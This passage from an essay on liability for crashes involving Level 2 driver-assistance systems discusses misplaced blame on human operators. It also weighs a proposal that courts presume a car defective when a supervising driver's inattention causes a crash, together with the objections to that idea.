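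Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Early accounts of both focused on the operators' mistakes, though confusing instruments or automation had left the operators with a poor understanding of what was happening. A Level 2 driver is in much the same position, because the driver does little for an hour and is then responsible for what happens in a second and a half.

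But the idea describes misplaced blame, so it doesn't determine how much blame a particular driver deserves. McGee could have left the phone on the floor, and the Philadelphia driver had been drinking. The idea fits better where the driver had no fair chance, such as when unseen condensation blocks a camera's view or the steering cuts out halfway round a bend.

In 2026 Koopman proposed that when a supervising driver's inattention causes a crash, courts should presume that the car was defective. In an ordinary American product liability case, the injured person has to prove the defect, usually with data that the maker holds. A presumption would shift that burden to the maker. If the presumption were rebuttable, the maker would have to show, for instance, that its monitoring had worked and that the driver had defeated it.

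The argument for this is that makers can foresee inattention and change a design that invites it, whereas the person in the stopped vehicle ahead can do nothing. It would also give makers a reason to record what the automation was doing, since they would find it hard to defend themselves without data.

The presumption is open to good objections. People look at phones in cars with no automation, so it would sometimes hold the maker responsible for inattention that its feature did not cause. Drunk drivers are an obvious problem, and many people would think it wrong to presume Ford responsible for the Philadelphia crash, although the NTSB found that Ford's design had contributed. Drivers might also take less care if somebody else is likely to pay. That worry seems weaker, because they would still risk injury and prosecution, and few people think about insurance before texting at the wheel.

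A more technical difficulty is that the presumption applies only if the driver was inattentive. It therefore gives makers a strong reason to improve driver monitoring but a much weaker one to detect fog, glare or a stopped lorry. If attention means looking at the road, the test-track drivers who watched an obstacle and hit it were attentive, so anyone they had injured would still have to prove the defect.
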